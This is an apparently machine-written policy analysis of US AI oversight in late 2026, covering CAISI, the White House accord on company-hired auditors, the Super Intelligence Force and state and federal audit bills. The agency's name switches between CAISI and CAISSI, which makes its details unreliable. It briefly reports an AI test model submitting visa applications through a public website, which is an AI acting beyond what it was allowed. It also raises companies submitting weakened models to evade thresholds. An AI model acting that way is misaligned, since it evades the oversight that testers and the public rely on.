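CAISI had little influence when it was more distant from the White House. According to Transformer, the June decision to force Anthropic's models offline resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, and CAISI's findings hardly mattered. A tester whom those advisers knew and trusted might have been able to tell them how serious the weakness was before they acted.

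Britain's experience also suggests that closeness to the head of government can help, and that it does not by itself prevent publication. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute has regularly published results.

The new reporting line may have a practical reason. The national cyber director's office has a few dozen staff and a large role in carrying out the order, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. An office that small cannot test many models itself, so it would make sense for it to want CAISSI's staff nearby. But it is not known whether they reported to this office.

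By November, little evidence supported the argument that closeness to Trump would bring the centre more money, as its regular funding was still $10 million a year. Congress sets that amount, so closeness would help mainly if Trump asked for more and legislators agreed. Legislators who think the White House is suppressing findings may be less likely to agree, although some might fund the centre to make it more independent.

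Congress could also give the centre influence by moving it out of NIST. Some members of the House science committee have discussed placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding dangers in American products. The Department of Energy already has national laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a security department would have its own reasons for secrecy, so a move would help the public only if the centre had a right to publish in its new department.

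CAISSI could keep most of the benefits of being close to the White House by briefing it first and publishing an unclassified summary after a fixed delay. Officials could ask CAISSI to remove a dangerous detail, but they should not be able to cancel the summary because its conclusion was inconvenient. An inspector general would check the deletions.

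## Company-hired evaluators and the remaining role of government, September–December 2026

In September 2026, while CAISI was publishing little about American models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed third-party evaluators, private testers who would work inside the companies. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called on the industry to slow the development of new models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

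An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and notice if the public version differed from the one testers saw. Several of the year's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, happened while companies were still testing their models, so a government test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent them.

An embedded evaluator depends on the host company, and one who can report alarming findings only to that company isn't much of a check on it. Boeing's certification engineers similarly depended on their employer before 2004, but they reported to a government agency.

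### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement one page long. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

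1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

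Large American companies have their accounts checked in roughly this way. Jay Clayton, the official now responsible for the accord, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those companies' financial reporting. After the Enron scandal, Congress also created a board that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The accord has no equivalent board. It also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

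Under the accord, auditors check only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". If a company decides to block only the crudest requests for attack code, and its filter catches every one of them, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even though a novice who phrased the request more carefully would still get help. The accord leaves the judgment of whether the controls are strong enough for the model to the companies, which promised to meet regularly and write standards together.

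Each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it. The accord doesn't guarantee the auditor any particular access, such as to model weights or records of past incidents. The findings go to the board committee, with no promise to share them with the government or the public. After a bad finding, the committee has to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company doesn't have to delay a release in the meantime. A board committee is still a better recipient than a safety team, since directors can overrule a chief executive. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a launch slips.

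Letting companies choose their auditors can weaken the audits even if everyone is honest. Suppose 40 per cent of qualified auditors would consider a certain weakness acceptable. A company choosing at random would have a 40 per cent chance of choosing one of them. If it could first ask three auditors for their views, the chance that at least one would accept the weakness would be 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). An outside body that assigned auditors to companies would remove this advantage.

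### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December members of the government's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

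The companies had only 28 days to hire an auditor. Few organisations have tested frontier models, so the companies will probably turn to ones they have worked with before. The auditors will start up to a month before the minimum standards are due. The first committee meetings may therefore show that a company has an auditor and a set of rules, but not much about whether the rules work. The milestones CNA reported did not include a date for the first completed audit or a commitment to publish one.

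Even so, the dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask the companies whom they hired, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are also members. The Force's leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

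The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027 if the count began that day, to give Trump a report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It has also commissioned a study of AI's risks from the president's science advisers. David Sacks, who persuaded Trump to cancel the signing of a voluntary testing order in May, will lead that study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. His well-known views on delay are a reason to look closely at how the study weighs the drawbacks of testing against the harm it might prevent.

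The Force has few known powers of its own. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to coordinate its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Force, as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

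The FTC could give the accord a little legal weight. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC might argue that a company did so if it publicly promised an audit and never hired an auditor. But the FTC would have a much harder time bringing a case against a company that carried out a weak audit and described it accurately.

The Force has been firmest about reporting incidents. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August, and another in May. Officials processed none of them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's leaders warning companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, the Force called reporting a national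 security duty, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty for failing to report.

Federal law probably does not already impose a general duty to report, since the Force's charter, according to Hindustan Times, proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches and hacks. On 4 November Michael said that the Force would set out all the laws that apply to AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help companies distinguish enforceable duties from requests.

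The Force's relationship to CAISSI is not publicly known. In a television interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. He said the government would not simply take the companies' word for it. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to do the checking, but published accounts of the Force's committees do not mention it. ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The clearest connection between the two bodies is Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He and Clayton run the Force's working group on the accord, and he reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports in June.

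It is also unclear how the accord relates to the unpublished framework for reviewing new models. The framework's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified, and the accord does not entitle auditors to know it. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls while the National Security Agency considered one of the company's models dangerous enough to need early review.

### Audits and monitors under state law

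Illinois law requires large developers to have an independent safety audit every year from 2028, so they cannot skip the audit when they expect a bad result. New California laws instead create a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Each state therefore supplies something the accord lacks. However, a place on California's register would show only that an auditor had met the entry conditions, not that it had done a particular audit well. The law firm's comparison does not cover who picks and pays the auditor in either state, what access the auditor gets, who reads the findings or what happens after a bad finding. Those terms matter as much as the legal duty. For example, if Illinois lets a company choose its auditor freely, the company can still look for a lenient one.

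| Scheme | Outside check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by each company | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| Illinois law | Annual independent audit | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 |
| California law | State process for validating auditors | Signed in autumn 2026 |
| California recommendations | Independent monitors for AI laboratories | Published 18 November; not law |
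| FRONTIER Act, in Congress | Independent verification organisations | Introduced in July; revised in November |

A report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom made recommendations that go well beyond auditing. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a catastrophe is imminent and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. The report also proposed security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

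The proposed monitors resemble the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed. The main difference would be that a company could not dismiss the monitors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said that he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

### What private evaluators do better

The best argument for private evaluators is that they can afford the work. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A thousandth of 1 per cent of that is $13 million, more than CAISSI's regular annual budget. Evaluators with clients like this can offer salaries that no government can match, hire people without a civil service competition and buy as much computing time as a test needs.

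Company-hired evaluators are also politically easier to support. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, named third-party auditing among the ideas that already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

But clients with that much money can influence the people they pay. Hashim and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, as claiming that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". The pressure he describes is plausible, but his claim is weak evidence about how many groups felt it, because he didn't name them and has advised a competitor, xAI. A company can also control what an evaluator sees, as OpenAI did when it limited METR's investigation in the summer.

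Private hiring may also worsen the government's staff shortage. Few people have experience testing frontier models, and six very rich companies were all looking for auditors in the same month. They may hire some of them from CAISSI or UK AISI.

### What a government tester can add

A government can use secret information to run a test or to judge how serious the result is. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". To judge that properly, an assessor might need to know which sensitive systems rely on the affected methods and what foreign spies can already decrypt. People would also have good reason to doubt such a reassurance if it came from an auditor hired by the company that made the discovery.

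A government body is also well placed to compare companies. OpenAI says that it increasingly makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a real competitive cost. It now wants shared thresholds, and a model that crossed one would need stronger safeguards before development continued. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

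perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* )

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

The companies' own perplexity figures may not be comparable, because their models can split text into tokens differently and a model does better on text it saw in training. A fair comparison needs the same private text for every model, a common unit such as the character, and access to each model's probabilities. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold might also submit a deliberately weakened version for testing, so the tester would have to confirm which model it had received.

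One private evaluator could do all this if every company hired it, but the accord lets each company choose its own. The companies could also exchange results directly, but Crowell & Moring warn that the companies' plan to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. They say plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government body could collect the results from each company separately, though it would still need the companies' consent or a law to get them.

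The government could also check the auditors, which would take far fewer staff than auditing every company. Suppose CAISSI rechecked two of the six signatories' audits each year, chosen at random, and found every fault in them. An auditor who overlooked a serious fault to please a client would have a one-in-three chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be more than three times the auditor's gain to make this unprofitable. Losing the right to audit any frontier developer would probably be enough. But CAISSI would need access to the auditor's records and the power to bar the auditor from future work, and the accord provides neither.

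Finally, an auditor works for its client, while a government body is supposed to work for the public. CAISSI has recently weakened this argument by not publishing its findings on American models, which leaves the public relying on the companies and their evaluators anyway. Any larger role for CAISSI would have to include a duty to publish.

Private and government evaluators therefore suit different jobs. Private evaluators are better at continuous work inside companies, such as watching a model during training and checking its controls every week. CAISSI could then spend its small budget on tests that need secret information, comparisons between companies and rechecking audits. It would also have to keep running some full tests itself to maintain its staff's skills.

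### Bills that would create a legal basis

The main attempt to give CAISI a basis in law began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. They split it into 11 bills for different committees to consider. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill on CAISI on 25 June. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said they could be recombined for a vote in December.

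He was still hopeful in late November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Russian newspaper reported that Republicans wanted to pass the legislation before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, and that the bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The committee's June version offered $20 million. The higher figure needs caution, because either the text had changed or the newspaper was describing a different version. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and any bill not passed before the new Congress opens will have to start again.

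The FRONTIER Act, which went to a different House committee in July, would require developers to publish information about their most powerful models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification organisations. The original package would have overridden state laws for three years on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones. Her revised version of 19 November sets a federal minimum instead. States can normally demand more than a federal minimum, so Illinois could probably keep its audits if they turned out to be stricter than the federal requirements.

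House Republicans have also proposed a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board created by the ROOT CAUSE Act would determine causes and recommend changes but have no power to enforce them. It would have a similar role to the National Transportation Safety Board, except that it would sit inside CISA. Because CISA helps run the review of new models, the board might have to investigate its own parent agency, a conflict that Congress removed from crash investigation in 1974.

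November's elections improved the prospects for stricter rules, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass them. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Trump has rejected binding regulation, so compulsory federal audits would probably need enough votes to override him.

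A law establishing and funding CAISSI should be easier to pass, since both parties backed the idea in committee. The new Democratic majorities can also investigate without passing a law. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised wide-ranging inquiries into AI companies and their ties to the White House, and a subpoena could produce the unpublished framework much sooner than a new law would.

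Britain has discussed legal powers for longer but has done less about them. Despite the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals and Labour's election promise, UK AISI still tests models by agreement. A minister who disliked its findings could block their publication without asking Parliament to change the law.
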